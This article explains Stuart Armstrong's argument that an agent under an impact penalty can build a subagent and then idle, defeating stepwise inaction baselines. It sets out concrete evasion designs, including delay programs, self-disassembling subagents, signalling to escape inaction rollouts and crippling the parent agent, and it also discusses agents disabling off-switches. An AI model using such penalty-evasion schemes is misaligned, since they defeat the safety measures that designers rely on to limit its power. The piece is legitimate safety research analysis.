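# Stuart Armstrong's Subagent Argument Against Stepwise Inaction Baselines in Impact Penalties

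## What is a stepwise inaction baseline, and why was it adopted?

An impact penalty is subtracted from an AI agent's reward to discourage the agent from changing the world, or its own power over the world, more than its task requires. The penalty compares the actual world with a baseline. One possible baseline, the stepwise inaction baseline, is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced it under that name. In February 2020, Stuart Armstrong, co-author of an early paper on impact penalties, argued in a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research, that an agent can defeat this baseline by building a second agent (a subagent) and then doing nothing. Whether his argument succeeds depends on exactly what each penalty compares.

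All these proposals respond to the worry that short instructions leave out most of the world. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) points out that shutting down the internet is one way to carry out the goal "filter spam". A designer could add a clause forbidding that, then another for the next disaster, but the list has no obvious end. The paper suggests a general penalty on impact instead.

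Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set the idea out in the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns which actions bring it reward. At time step t the agent finds itself in a state s_t, takes an action a_t, collects a task reward R0 for the job its designers gave it, and moves to a new state. With an impact penalty, the agent's reward at each step becomes

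R0(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state is from it, and β is the weight given to that difference. The weight must be low enough to allow some large effects. An agent making an omelette must break eggs, so the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty for the eggs. But the few seconds an agent saves by walking through a vase should not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

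Krakovna and colleagues' main conceptual step was to choose the baseline s′ and the deviation measure d separately, because each creates different bad incentives. Using a state as the baseline does not imply that the state is good. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes baselines in this literature as reference points for measuring impact, not standards of performance.

### Measuring the difference

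Two of the three penalties in Armstrong's argument use the notion of value. For a reward R, the value V_R(s) is the expected discounted total of R that the agent would collect from state s if it followed the best policy for R. Discounting multiplies each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step the agent must wait. The action value Q_R(s, a) is the same quantity for an agent that first takes action a and then follows the best policy. If R pays 1, once, when the agent reaches a certain button, and the button is 8 steps away, then with γ = 0.9 the value is 0.9⁸, or about 0.430.

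Turner and colleagues call this quantity attainable utility, and their penalty, attainable utility preservation (AUP), measures how much an action changes it. The designer picks a set of auxiliary rewards, which the agent has no instruction to collect and which serve only as gauges. One of the agent's actions must be the no-op, ∅, which means doing nothing for one step. The penalty for taking action a in state s is then

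Penalty(s, a) = Σ_R |Q_R(s, a) − Q_R(s, ∅)|

where the sum runs over the auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues divide it by the sum of the no-op values Q_R(s, ∅), so that the size of the auxiliary rewards does not matter, and multiply by a weight λ, which plays the part of β.

Let the button be the only auxiliary reward. If the agent takes one step towards it, the distance falls to 7 and the attainable utility of the resulting state is 0.9⁷ = 0.478. Had the agent done nothing it would still stand 8 steps away, at 0.430. The penalty is the difference, 0.048. A no-op costs 0, since it leaves nothing to subtract. (Strictly, the Q-values discount both figures by one more step and give 0.043. Armstrong's own examples compare the values of the resulting states, which is where 0.048 comes from. After the division by the no-op value the result is 0.111 either way.)

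A step away from the button is penalised too, because the penalty uses the absolute value of the change in attainable utility. Turner and colleagues concede that penalising gains in ability seems confusing at first, but they do so to stop the agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent that expects its operators to shut it down can raise its attainable utility for almost any reward by preventing them, so if only losses were penalised, it could disable the switch without penalty.

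Relative reachability (RR), the penalty of Krakovna and colleagues, does count losses alone. Define the reachability of state y from state x as γ raised to the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y by the best route, averaged over chance where the environment is random. A state 8 steps away has reachability 0.430, and a state that the agent can never reach has reachability 0. Then

d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(Reach(s′; y) − Reach(s; y), 0)

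where S is the set of all states, |S| is their number and y runs over them. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline state. Averaging over all states repairs a fault in a simpler measure, which looks only at whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. Under that simpler measure the penalty reaches its maximum with the first broken vase, and the next ninety-nine are free.

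RR and AUP are formally similar. Krakovna and colleagues treat both as members of one family in which the designer chooses some sources of value, computes the change in each, and sums the changes with a function that counts either losses only or both losses and gains. This function matters a good deal to Armstrong's conclusions.

Armstrong and Levinstein's proposed penalty, twenty billion questions, instead has the designer list an enormous number of facts about the world, as varied as possible, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty grows with the difference between the values expected if the AI is active and those expected if it is not. No single fact needs to be important, since the hope is that an AI cannot seize much power without changing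 some of them.

These definitions differ in whether they refer to a particular agent. AUP and RR are indexical because each depends on what one specific agent could achieve if it tried. Twenty billion questions is non-indexical, since it concerns only how the world turns out, regardless of who caused it. Naiff and Goel (2023) make the same distinction in *Low-impact agency*, as does Armstrong in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. However, even when the measure of difference is non-indexical, the baseline can refer to a particular agent, as in "the state that would have followed had this agent done nothing just now".

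### Choosing the baseline state

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began work. But the world changes even when the agent does nothing, and the agent is penalized for those changes too. It can therefore reduce its penalty by preventing them, for example by stopping people from eating their lunch. Krakovna and colleagues call this incentive "interference". Turner had earlier discussed a closely related problem as "clinginess".

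One can filter out such changes by asking what would have happened without the agent. The initial inaction baseline is the state that would have held had the agent done nothing since the start. Armstrong and Levinstein used a version of it, comparing the world with one in which nobody ever successfully switched the AI on. To make that alternative a real possibility, they imagined the start signal passing through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. The human eats lunch in the inactive world too, so the agent gains nothing by interfering.

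But the initial inaction baseline creates a different incentive, called offsetting. Suppose an agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase falls off the end and breaks. In the inactive world, the vase breaks. After the rescue, the actual world therefore differs from the baseline by some amount p, and the agent is penalized for that difference at every step while the vase stays whole. With γ = 0.9, the total penalty is p + 0.9p + 0.81p + …, or 10p. The agent can avoid most of this penalty by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break.

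The stepwise inaction baseline removes both incentives by updating the point of comparison at each step. The alternative world shares the whole history up to the agent's latest action and differs only in that action. Other people's lunches appear in both worlds, so they don't add to the penalty. The agent is penalized for rescuing the vase once, at the step when it acts. From the next step on, the rescued vase is part of the baseline, so putting it back would be a new deviation with a new penalty.

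Krakovna and colleagues adopted the stepwise baseline in a revision of their 2018 paper. They tested the baselines in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a sushi dish travels along a belt towards a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off. The other has the vase on its belt. The outcomes below hold both for RR with discounting and for the AUP difference measure with its absolute value.

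| Baseline | Sushi world | Vase world |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent removes the sushi | Agent rescues the vase and leaves it |
| Initial inaction | Agent leaves the sushi alone | Agent rescues the vase, then puts it back |
| Stepwise inaction | Agent leaves the sushi alone | Agent rescues the vase and leaves it |

The researchers chose the β that gave the best behaviour for each penalty in each world, so a badly chosen weight does not explain the failures. One exception to the pattern is RR without discounting (γ = 1), which behaves well in the vase world even with the initial inaction baseline. The agent can always undo the removal of the vase, so every state stays reachable and there is no penalty to offset.

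Turner and colleagues reached a similar verdict by changing one design choice of AUP at a time and testing each version in five gridworlds. The full version, with the stepwise baseline, behaved well in all five. With the initial inaction baseline it failed only the vase test, and with the starting-state baseline it failed two tests, one of them for interference. These results are good evidence about interference and offsetting, but they provide little evidence about agents that build things, because the agents in these worlds could only move in four directions or stand still, and push or block whatever they touched.

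The same reasoning still appears in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025), which adopts the stepwise baseline because it avoids penalising one action several times and does not penalise inaction.

Turner knew from the outset that the choice had a drawback. He presented an early form of the idea in the post *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, aiming to avoid penalizing the agent for what humans freely decide to do. In the same post, he acknowledged that an agent able to manipulate humans could avoid penalties by getting them to do harmful things for it. The definition treats what others do in response to the agent as part of the background, without distinguishing free responses from ones the agent engineered.

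### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

Krakovna raised a further difficulty in the comments under that post. She reversed the vase example, so that the vase starts out safe on the floor and the agent puts it on the belt, where it will break a few steps later. Immediately after the action, the vase is intact in both the actual and the alternative world, so the comparison shows hardly any difference. By the time the vase reaches the end of the belt, the agent's action is part of the past that both worlds share, so the vase breaks in both and the agent is never penalized for the breakage.

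The remedy is an inaction rollout, a prediction of what follows if the agent does nothing for several more steps. The designer runs one rollout from the actual state and another from the baseline state, then compares the two futures. Krakovna described this in a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* as comparing the agent's action followed by k no-ops with k + 1 no-ops. The vase rides along the belt and breaks in the first future, but stays on the floor in the second.

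Turner and colleagues compare the futures at a single later time step, which is simple to compute but ignores anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences at all later steps, weighting the one k steps ahead by (1 − γ)γᵏ. Suppose the vase breaks two steps after the agent sets it down, that until then the agent could still save it with negligible effort, and that the breakage permanently lowers some value by D. The differences at k = 0 and k = 1 are then about zero, and with γ = 0.9 the weighted later differences add up to 0.9² · D = 0.81D, compared with about zero without rollouts.

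In an off-switch example from Turner and colleagues, operators will shut the agent down unless it disables the switch within its first two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on. An agent that waits one step can still disable the switch on the next, so a one-step comparison makes disabling it now look like a minor change. Turner and colleagues put the penalty at 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9. In their experiments, AUP without rollouts disabled the switch at ordinary penalty weights, while AUP with rollouts did not.

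With rollouts, the penalty for a no-op is still exactly zero. If the agent's last action was a no-op, then "the action followed by k no-ops" and "k + 1 no-ops" are the same sequence, so both rollouts predict the same future. The effects of the agent's earlier actions, however large, appear in both predictions and cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

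## How does building a subagent switch off the stepwise penalty?

Armstrong's argument concerns an agent, A, that is subject to the penalty and builds a subagent, SA. Under the stepwise baseline, an agent that does nothing incurs no penalty, so once SA is running, A can do nothing indefinitely without being penalized for what SA does. A can then be penalized only for building SA, and it can do that without changing its own attainable utility.

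### A no-op costs nothing, whatever SA does

*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* proves the first step in a few lines. Let ρ(s_t, s′_t) be any measure of the difference between the actual state and the baseline state. If A has just chosen ∅, then s_t and s′_t are the same state and ρ is zero. The proof assumes only that a state does not differ from itself, so it covers AUP, RR and even twenty billion questions, whose list of facts mentions no agent. Even if SA changed every fact on the list during that turn, it would have made the same changes in the baseline world.

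The proof assumes a deterministic world. If the world is random, the actual state can differ from the baseline even after a no-op, and Armstrong concedes in a footnote that ρ then mixes an impact penalty with a measure of the environment's randomness. Turner's version of AUP avoids this problem because it compares expected values, which are equal after a no-op no matter how random the world is.

SA can therefore pursue the task reward R0 on the single condition that A remains able to do nothing.

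### Building SA in the teleporter world

Armstrong's post *Appendix* (2020) works through the second step in a small simulated world. A stands in a very long corridor with a blue button at the far end, and R0 gives a reward of 1 when a robot presses it. The corridor wall has an alcove with a teleporter every three squares. A robot that reaches one permanently gains the ability to teleport anywhere, which is this world's equivalent of becoming very powerful. To prevent this, the designer adds one auxiliary reward R, which gives Ω for standing on a red button. The red button is cut off from the rest of the world, so only a robot that can teleport can reach it.

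When A is k moves from the nearest teleporter, its best plan for R takes k moves and then one jump, so its attainable utility is Ωγ^(k+1). A starts two moves away, where its attainable utility is 0.9³Ω = 0.729Ω. With a penalty weight of 1, moving one step closer raises this to 0.81Ω and incurs a penalty of 0.081Ω, while moving one step further away lowers it to 0.656Ω and incurs a penalty of 0.073Ω. If Ω is above 14, either penalty is larger than any reward A can get from the blue button.

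A therefore zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from the nearest teleporter, and reaches the blue button on foot. So far the penalty does its job. (It does so only because alcoves line the whole corridor. With teleporters at the two ends alone, a large Ω would stop A from moving towards the button at all.)

Suppose the parts of a second robot, SA, are within A's reach. A assembles SA in a neighbouring square while staying two moves from a teleporter. A can never reach the red button faster by using the half-built SA than by walking to the teleporter, so its attainable utility stays at 0.729Ω and the building incurs no penalty. Once A stops, SA walks to the teleporter in two moves and jumps to the blue button on the third. A gains from building SA whenever its own walk to the blue button would take over three turns longer than the building. If the walk takes 50 turns and the building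 takes 10, R0 is worth 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.005, to A if it walks and 0.9¹³, or 0.254, if it builds SA.

One commenter on the post noticed that R0 has to reward button presses by SA as well as by A. Armstrong agreed, and added that if A itself had to be at the button, SA could cripple it and carry it there. SA could even take A apart. If the penalty counts only gains in attainable utility, dismantling A incurs no penalty. If it counts losses too, SA can first commit itself to teleporting to the red button whenever A asks. A never asks, but because it could, its attainable utility doesn't fall.

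### The waiting program

In the teleporter world, SA never goes near the red button. Armstrong's later summary of the series, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (February 2020), covers a harder case, in which R gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on the red button. SA's movements can now change A's attainable utility, because A could get that reward by standing back and letting SA press the button.

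Suppose the red button is 8 squares from A and 7 from SA, and SA's program would send it straight there. On the turn A switches SA on, A's attainable utility rises from 0.9⁸ = 0.430 to 0.9⁷ = 0.478, so A incurs a penalty of 0.048. Armstrong's solution is a program that makes SA stand still for its first two turns before doing whatever A wanted it to do. SA would then need 9 turns to reach the button, while A could still walk there in 8, so A's attainable utility stays at 0.430.

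A assembles SA's body without its legs, loads the program, and then attaches the legs and switches SA on. None of these steps changes the length of A's own route to the red button. Once SA is on, A takes the action ∅, and two turns later SA is free.

A fixed delay works here because both robots move one square per turn, so SA cannot overtake A if A sets off first. A faster SA might beat A to the button or block its way, and then switching SA on would change A's attainable utility. For the general case, Armstrong replaces the delay with a program that reacts to A's actions.

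### The general construction

*In theory* (13 February 2020) uses Turner's penalty and makes the following assumptions:

1. A builds SA in a single action, "build".
2. A can make its own policy visible to SA.
3. SA can disassemble itself and so restore the state in which nobody had assembled it.
4. SA has a working policy π_SA which yields, for every auxiliary reward R, no more than Q_R(s, ∅).
5. On its first turn SA obeys a fixed rule: if A has switched to the best policy for some R, disassemble; otherwise follow π_SA.

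Q_R(s, build) is the reward A would collect if it built SA and then followed the best policy for R. If A follows that policy, it triggers the rule and SA dismantles itself. This leaves A where it would have been after a no-op, so Q_R(s, build) = Q_R(s, ∅). This holds for each auxiliary reward, so the whole penalty for building SA is zero.

The yield of π_SA is capped because Q_R assumes that A does the best it can for R, which could include leaving SA running. In the red button example, the button is 8 steps from A and worth 0.430. If SA, left to itself, would press it in 5 turns, A's best plan for R would be to let it. The attainable utility would rise to 0.590, and building SA would incur a penalty of 0.160. If SA needs 9 turns, leaving it running is worth only 0.387 to A, so the attainable utility stays at 0.430 and there is no penalty. A commenter on *Subagents and impact measures, full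 and fully illustrated* inferred that if A wants an auxiliary reward for its own purposes, it can build an SA slightly worse at getting it than A is, and let SA press the button without A incurring a penalty.

The construction works because AUP measures A's power by what A would achieve if it switched to maximising R. SA behaves well only if A makes that switch, which A never does.

Self-disassembly is convenient but not required. SA only has to help or hinder A enough to make Q_R(s, build) equal to Q_R(s, ∅), and Armstrong thinks it would be surprising if no policy between full help and full obstruction did so. SA could also choose randomly between two policies, since the Q-values are expectations. Suppose full help would get A to the button in 6 turns (0.531) and full obstruction would keep it away permanently. An SA that helps with probability 0.81 then gives 0.81 × 0.531 = 0.430, the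 same value as without SA. SA does not have to balance all the auxiliary rewards at once, because it can see A's policy and balance only the reward that A has switched to.

This risks being circular, because SA's behaviour depends on whether A is acting optimally for R, while what is optimal for R depends on SA's behaviour. When a commenter raised this, Armstrong answered that A wrote SA's program and so can predict its reactions, and that SA can run the same calculation. A simpler solution is to program SA to get out of the way as soon as A starts to move. Moving towards the red button is then always best for R, and SA does not have to compute anything.

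A must design the right program for SA first, hardwire it, and then build the body around it. If A finished the body while the program could still be changed, A could direct SA toward any auxiliary reward, which could raise A's attainable utility for all of them.

The argument depends most on the assumption that A builds SA in one action, and Armstrong says the step-by-step construction is the part most open to criticism. A real build takes many actions, and each can shift A's ability to collect some auxiliary reward. For instance, parts that go into SA are no longer available for anything else, and SA will have to make up the loss. Armstrong gives worked examples in which no step incurs a penalty. He also argues that since nobody has proved such a construction impossible, a superintelligent agent should manage it in most situations. That is a reason for a designer not to rely on the penalty,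 but it does not show that a penalty-free construction exists for a large and varied set of auxiliary rewards.

### Krakovna's objection: the missing rollouts

Krakovna, who posts on the forum as Vika, objected in the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that examining a stepwise baseline without rollouts is of little use, because such a baseline fails to penalise any delayed effect, with or without subagents. On this view, SA escapes the penalty for the same reason as the vase that breaks on the conveyor belt. This seems right about the mechanism, but SA should worry a designer more, because A has a standing reason to build something that goes on working for R0, while the vase breaks only as a by-product.

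With inaction rollouts, the penalty for switching SA on also covers what SA does while A stands still. Krakovna pointed to two features of the teleporter world that still let SA escape the penalty: R gives a reward only when A itself presses the red button, and SA never goes to that button. If both features are removed, the rollouts do penalize switching SA on. In the world of the waiting program, an SA that heads for the red button is one square away after two idle turns and six moves. A's attainable utility is then 0.9, compared with 0.430 in the future without SA. The two-turn wait only delays this difference of 0.470, which the rollouts include in the penalty.

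Krakovna concluded that A can avoid the penalty only by building subagents that achieve none of the auxiliary rewards, and that a designer can choose rewards that any subagent would achieve. One such reward is given for reaching any state other than the one just before SA's creation. If nothing changes while A does nothing, the world stays in that state without SA but soon leaves it with SA.

Armstrong replied that such a reward requires the designer to define a subagent, which may be impossible. Krakovna's argument is stronger here, because the designer only needs to recognise the starting state. But the example works only in a world that does not change on its own. In a world with moving traffic and people going about their day, both futures leave the starting state immediately, so the reward is the same for both.

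Armstrong's other reply, which is harder to answer, is that the penalty for creating SA must be higher than the penalty for the alternatives. Doing nothing forever will always have a lower penalty, but designers want the agent to do its job and will set the penalty weight low enough to let it. Suppose the job takes A 20 actions with a penalty of 0.05 each, for a discounted total of 0.439. If creating SA adds a penalty of 0.2 and nothing afterwards, the penalty measure counts it as the lower-impact choice. Krakovna agreed that this is the right comparison, but insisted that the penalty for creating SA would reflect whatever impact SA goes on to have in the rollouts.

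Krakovna also gave a reason why the alternatives to building a subagent may incur large penalties. When an agent drives a car along a winding road, the inaction rollout predicts at every bend that the car will crash if the agent does nothing. Each turn of the wheel therefore counts as a large impact, and the agent is penalized repeatedly for staying on the road. Handing the wheel to a subagent would end these repeated penalties. Krakovna called this a general flaw of inaction rollouts that needs fixing.

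By 2021 she had given up on the stepwise baseline because of delayed effects, not subagents. In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2021), she described an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. From the next step on, the baseline includes the open door and the wind or burglars that may come through it. Closing the door is then a deviation from the baseline, so the agent incurs a penalty for preventing harm that it made possible.

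### Signalling to SA during a rollout

Armstrong gave a fuller answer in *(In)action rollouts* (18 February 2020) and revised it in the illustrated summary. Both posts generalise the rollout by predicting what happens if A follows some fixed policy π0 for several turns, rather than taking several no-ops, and then maximises R. A programs SA to keep A's ability to maximise R at the level it would have had without SA for as long as A follows π0. SA can otherwise do anything, and this one restriction ends once A departs from π0.

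A follows π0 in both predicted futures, so its attainable utility is the same in each and creating SA incurs no penalty. In reality, A plays ∅. On the first turn when π0 would have chosen a different action, SA can tell that it is not in the predicted future and can then act freely.

Krakovna doubted that SA could hold every relevant value at its baseline level unless it did nothing. Armstrong replied that this depends on how early SA can detect which reward A will pursue. If SA knows at once, it has only one value to control, whereas waiting until the rollout ends means keeping control of many, which restricts it much more. But these restrictions apply only while A follows π0, and the real A stops following it almost immediately.

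The escape fails if π0 is inaction, as it is in the penalties of Krakovna and Turner. A's actual and predicted behavior are then identical, so SA cannot tell them apart. Armstrong at first thought that A could signal the difference. In the original version of the illustrated summary, A did this by spinning on the spot, and *(In)action rollouts* suggests using a near no-op with a tiny impact of its own.

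A forum user called Gurkenglas found the flaw. Spinning is itself an action, so the penalty compares spinning and then doing nothing with doing nothing throughout. In the first future SA gets its signal and moves around widely, while in the second it stays put. A is therefore penalized for everything SA does after the signal. Armstrong accepted this and corrected the post, where he now writes that SA would never be completely free under an inaction rollout. The same objection defeats the near-no-op. In the comments on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong advised designers to use the same policy for the baseline step and the rollout, since any mismatch gives SA its signal.

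A true inaction rollout does constrain SA. Once A has completed SA, A really will play no-ops, so the rollout from the actual state predicts what SA will do, while the rollout from the baseline state is a world where SA was never completed. The initial inaction baseline makes the same comparison, but starts from the beginning of the run instead of the creation of SA. One commenter objected that the two baselines agree only on the first step, because the stepwise baseline moves its starting point forward every turn. Armstrong replied that they coincide in this case because A never acts again.

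The total penalties still differ. Suppose SA permanently shifts one value by D, starting n turns after its creation. With γ = 0.9 and the weights (1 − γ)γᵏ that Krakovna and colleagues use, A receives a single penalty of 0.9ⁿD when it creates SA. An initial inaction baseline without rollouts would give a penalty of D on every turn from the nth onwards, for a discounted total of 10 × 0.9ⁿD. A designer can make up the factor of ten by raising the penalty weight, but that also increases the penalty for A's ordinary actions.

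According to Armstrong's exchange with Krakovna, a true inaction rollout in the teleporter world stops SA from pressing the red button but not from taking the teleporter.

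## Does a baseline fixed at the start survive, and what follows for relative reachability and AUP?

In the teleporter world, then, SA may gain a power that A may not gain, provided SA never uses it on the red button. Armstrong found the general rule behind this only after Krakovna had criticised his first comparison of the three penalties. In that comparison, a table, he listed whether A could build SA under each penalty and whether A would gain by it. He concluded that A would gain under AUP but not under twenty billion questions, and that for RR the answer "depends on baseline". Krakovna commented that the table mixed the effect of the baseline with that of the difference measure. She expected that AUP would also avoid the problem if it used the initial inaction baseline, and she suspected that twenty billion questions would have the problem if it used the stepwise one.

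Her suspicion was correct, because a no-op incurs no penalty on any measure under the stepwise baseline. Her expectation about AUP was half right.

### The two-button gridworld

To separate the halves, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* reuses the world of the waiting program. A is 8 squares from the red button, and R gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot presses it. The task reward R0 works the same way for a blue button further east. A short corridor to the blue button runs right past the red one, and a long, winding corridor stays far from it.

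Nothing in this world changes unless A acts, so the initial inaction baseline is always the starting state, in which A's attainable utility is 0.9⁸ = 0.430. Armstrong begins with a penalty on gains alone:

max(V_R(s_t) − 0.430, 0)

A incurs no penalty as long as it stays at least 8 squares from the red button. The short corridor would take it within one square of the button, where its attainable utility is 0.9 and the penalty is 0.470. If the penalty weight is high, the best route A can walk is the winding corridor, which takes 28 turns and makes the blue button worth 0.9²⁸ = 0.052.

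SA can take the short corridor and reach the blue button in 9 turns. If A needs 5 turns to build SA, the reward arrives after 14 turns and is worth 0.229, more than four times what A would get without building it. Building SA is worthwhile whenever it takes fewer than 19 turns and incurs no penalty. A can avoid that penalty much as before, by programming SA to stay still until A is visibly not pursuing R.

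When SA stands next to the red button, it could press the button in one move, but the penalty measures only A's ability. A is still at the start, 8 moves away, so its attainable utility is still 0.430.

A can take the winding corridor without penalty only because a one-way door just west of the blue button leaves a robot beyond it no short way back to the red button. Without the door, A would come within 8 squares of the red button towards the end of the detour and start to incur penalties. SA could make the trip while A stayed put and incurred none. Building SA could then be A's best plan even if the building itself carried some penalty, because every other way of doing the job would carry a larger one.

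The teleporter world gives the same result. However, *Appendix* calls the initial inaction baseline less "clean" than the stepwise one, especially where the world changes by itself, and leaves open whether a suitable SA would then be easier or harder to build.

### What A gives up, and what SA still may not do

All this assumes that A cannot give SA orders. Suppose SA is next to the red button and would obey if A shouted "go south!". A's best policy for R is then to shout, so its attainable utility rises to 0.9 and it incurs the same 0.470 penalty as if it had walked there itself. An obedient SA would have to take the winding corridor like A, so A can benefit from the short one only by building a subagent that it does not fully control.

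The penalty can also limit where A sends SA. Suppose the red button is in the short corridor, so that any robot going that way must step on it. Once SA sets off, A's best policy for R is to wait and let SA press the button. A's attainable utility rises from 0.9⁷ = 0.478, when SA is 7 squares away, to 1 when SA arrives. The penalties over those eight states, each measured against 0.430 and discounted from the moment SA starts, total 1.37, while the reward from the blue button is never more than 1. With a penalty weight of 1 or higher, A therefore does better by sending SA the long way. In the version without the door, A still gains from sending SA that way, because SA can use the last part of the winding corridor without penalty and A cannot.

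Armstrong illustrates the difference with another auxiliary reward, R′, which a robot gets only if it stays on the red button for an odd number of turns. SA can now go straight across, as long as it waits on the button for one extra turn. Waiting doesn't work for A, because its attainable utility for R′ is what it would get if it were trying to get R′, and a robot trying to do that would not wait the extra turn. So A has to avoid becoming more able to get R′, while SA only has to avoid getting it.

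### When the penalty is on lost power

RR counts only losses, and a second version of the gridworld tests this kind of penalty. The red button is now off the long corridor, 15 turns from A, so the baseline value is 0.9¹⁵ = 0.206, and A is penalised if its attainable utility falls below that. If SA can move on its own, A can send it straight to the blue button and wait. A keeps the ability to reach the red button that the penalty is meant to protect, so it isn't penalised.

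If there are no spare legs, A must give SA its own, and it is penalized for immobilizing itself whether or not SA goes to the red button. An immobile A can collect R only if SA presses the button. If SA acts independently and never goes there, A's attainable utility drops to 0 and A incurs a penalty of 0.206 at every step. If SA does go there within 15 turns, A incurs no penalty until the button is pressed. The button works only once, so A's attainable utility is 0 from then on, and the later penalties total 10 × 0.206, or 2.06, when discounted to the step of the first one.

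An obedient SA solves this. As long as A could order SA to the red button in time, A's attainable utility does not drop, and A can order SA to the blue button instead.

A can therefore avoid a penalty on gains by building a subagent it does not control, and a penalty on losses by building one it does. AUP penalizes both, so A needs something in between. Suppose A starts 8 squares from the red button and gives SA the only pair of legs. SA must promise to press the red button if A asks, and must ensure that this would take exactly 8 turns. Armstrong compares this to someone who must neither hold much cash nor lose the ability to get it, and so spends the cash but keeps a bank card. In the extreme case, SA shuts A in a box and promises to obey A's orders, which A will never give.

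### The excess-power proof

Armstrong's general result uses the family of penalties that Krakovna and colleagues defined:

D = Σ_k w_k f(V_k(s_t) − V_k(s′_t))

For RR, k indexes states and V_k is the reachability of state k. For AUP, k indexes auxiliary rewards and V_k is the attainable utility for reward k. The weights w_k are positive, and f turns a change in value into a penalty. The value that results from particular policies is v_k, and V_k is the highest v_k the agent can get. SA's program σ determines what SA does for each policy π_A that A might follow.

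The excess power of A is the most that A could achieve above the baseline, given SA's program:

P_k(A) = max over π_A of v_k(s_t; π_A, σ(π_A)) − V_k(s′_t)

The excess power of the pair is what the two could achieve if both of them wanted it:

P_k(A, SA) = max over π_A and π_SA of v_k(s_t; π_A, π_SA) − V_k(s′_t)

The second is at least as large as the first because σ(π_A) is one of the policies SA could follow, so the second maximum includes every option in the first and usually more. Under the initial inaction baseline, A cannot affect V_k(s′_t), so it acts as a constant in both lines.

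A penalty on losses uses f(x) = max(−x, 0), which never rises as x rises. The pair has at least as much excess power as A, so its penalty is no larger than A's, for each k and therefore in total. Suppose the baseline value is 0.430, A alone could now get 0.387, and the pair could get 0.478. A's penalty is 0.043, and the pair's would be 0. A designer who keeps A's losses small therefore keeps the pair's losses small too, without having to mention SA.

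For a penalty on gains, f(x) = max(x, 0), and the inequality runs the other way. The pair's penalty is at least as large as A's, and limiting A's does not limit the pair's. One weaker bound survives. Whatever policy A really follows, it cannot yield more than A's best policy for k would, so

v_k(s_t; π_A, σ(π_A)) − V_k(s′_t) ≤ P_k(A)

In the gridworld, when SA stands next to the red button, the pair's excess power is 0.9 − 0.430 = 0.470 and A's is 0. They will actually collect 0 of R, which is well within the bound, because SA is about to keep walking.

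AUP uses the absolute value, which is the sum of the two functions. It therefore limits how much ability the pair can lose and how much of each auxiliary reward they actually collect, but not how much they could collect.

Armstrong gives two conditions for A to bring the penalty to zero when SA has crippled A with A's help. While A does nothing, SA must not raise any auxiliary value above its baseline level, and if A asked for one of them, SA must be able to raise it to at least that level. These conditions rule out only the losses that AUP penalizes. To rule out the gains as well, SA must also stop at the baseline level when asked, as the SA that takes exactly 8 turns does. A powerful SA could presumably do that for one reward, but the proof does not show that some SA can always do it for many. However, A only needs a lower penalty than it would incur by doing the job itself.

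### The verdicts

*Subagents and impact measures*, a short companion post from the same month, collects Armstrong's conclusions in two tables. Combined, they come to this:

| Penalty | Can A build SA? | Neutralised under stepwise inaction? | Neutralised under initial inaction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | Yes | No |
| RR (penalizes losses) | Yes | Yes | No |
| AUP (penalizes losses and gains) | Probably | Yes | Mostly |

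Twenty billion questions does not stop A from building SA, because the penalty stays at zero until a listed fact changes. If SA changes one, the penalty rises as if A had changed it. Armstrong acknowledges that A might build SA somewhere the listed facts don't cover, but A would have the same reason to go there itself, so SA creates no new problem.

RR does not penalize building SA either, provided that the states it uses leave out details about A and any subagents. With the initial inaction baseline, A cannot use SA to avoid the penalty for losing access to states. This protection covers only lost access, because RR never limited gains in power. The initial inaction baseline also brings back the incentive to offset, although RR without discounting avoided that in the vase world.

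AUP still limits how much power is lost but mostly stops limiting how much is gained. Armstrong remarked that the reverse would have been better for low impact. He said AUP roughly turns into twenty billion questions, because SA has to leave certain quantities alone but may otherwise become as strong as it likes. He also noted that even this comparison is too generous to AUP. SA can probably grow very powerful without changing any of the auxiliary rewards much, and can then take control of them all, unless someone has chosen those rewards, like the twenty billion questions, so that any expansion by an AI disturbs some of them.

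Armstrong granted that the verdicts technically depend on f, not on whether the penalty measures reachability or attainable utility. But he felt that they undermine the spirit of AUP much more than that of RR. SA defeats AUP's intended method of controlling an agent, which is to limit its power, but leaves intact RR's intended method of controlling side effects, which is to keep many states within the agent's reach. Turner's account of what impact penalties are for makes this worse for AUP. He has named two aims, preventing catastrophic power-seeking and preventing undesirable side effects, and thinks that for a superhuman agent the second is hopeless without the first.

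A comment on the companion post asked whether AUP could get RR's immunity by using auxiliary rewards for being in particular states. The reply was that the two have the same formal problem in terms of excess power, but differ in practice because AUP is meant to keep power low and RR is meant to keep it high. The proof supports this reply. Changing the rewards changes V_k, but the immunity comes from f. To get it, AUP would have to stop penalizing gains, and then it would no longer stop an agent from disabling its off-switch.

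### Why not add SA's power to the penalty?

The obvious remedy is to penalize A for the excess power that A and SA have together, because SA could turn south when it stands next to the red button, and A could have programmed it to do so. But a designer would have to specify in advance what counts as a subagent and what policies it could follow.

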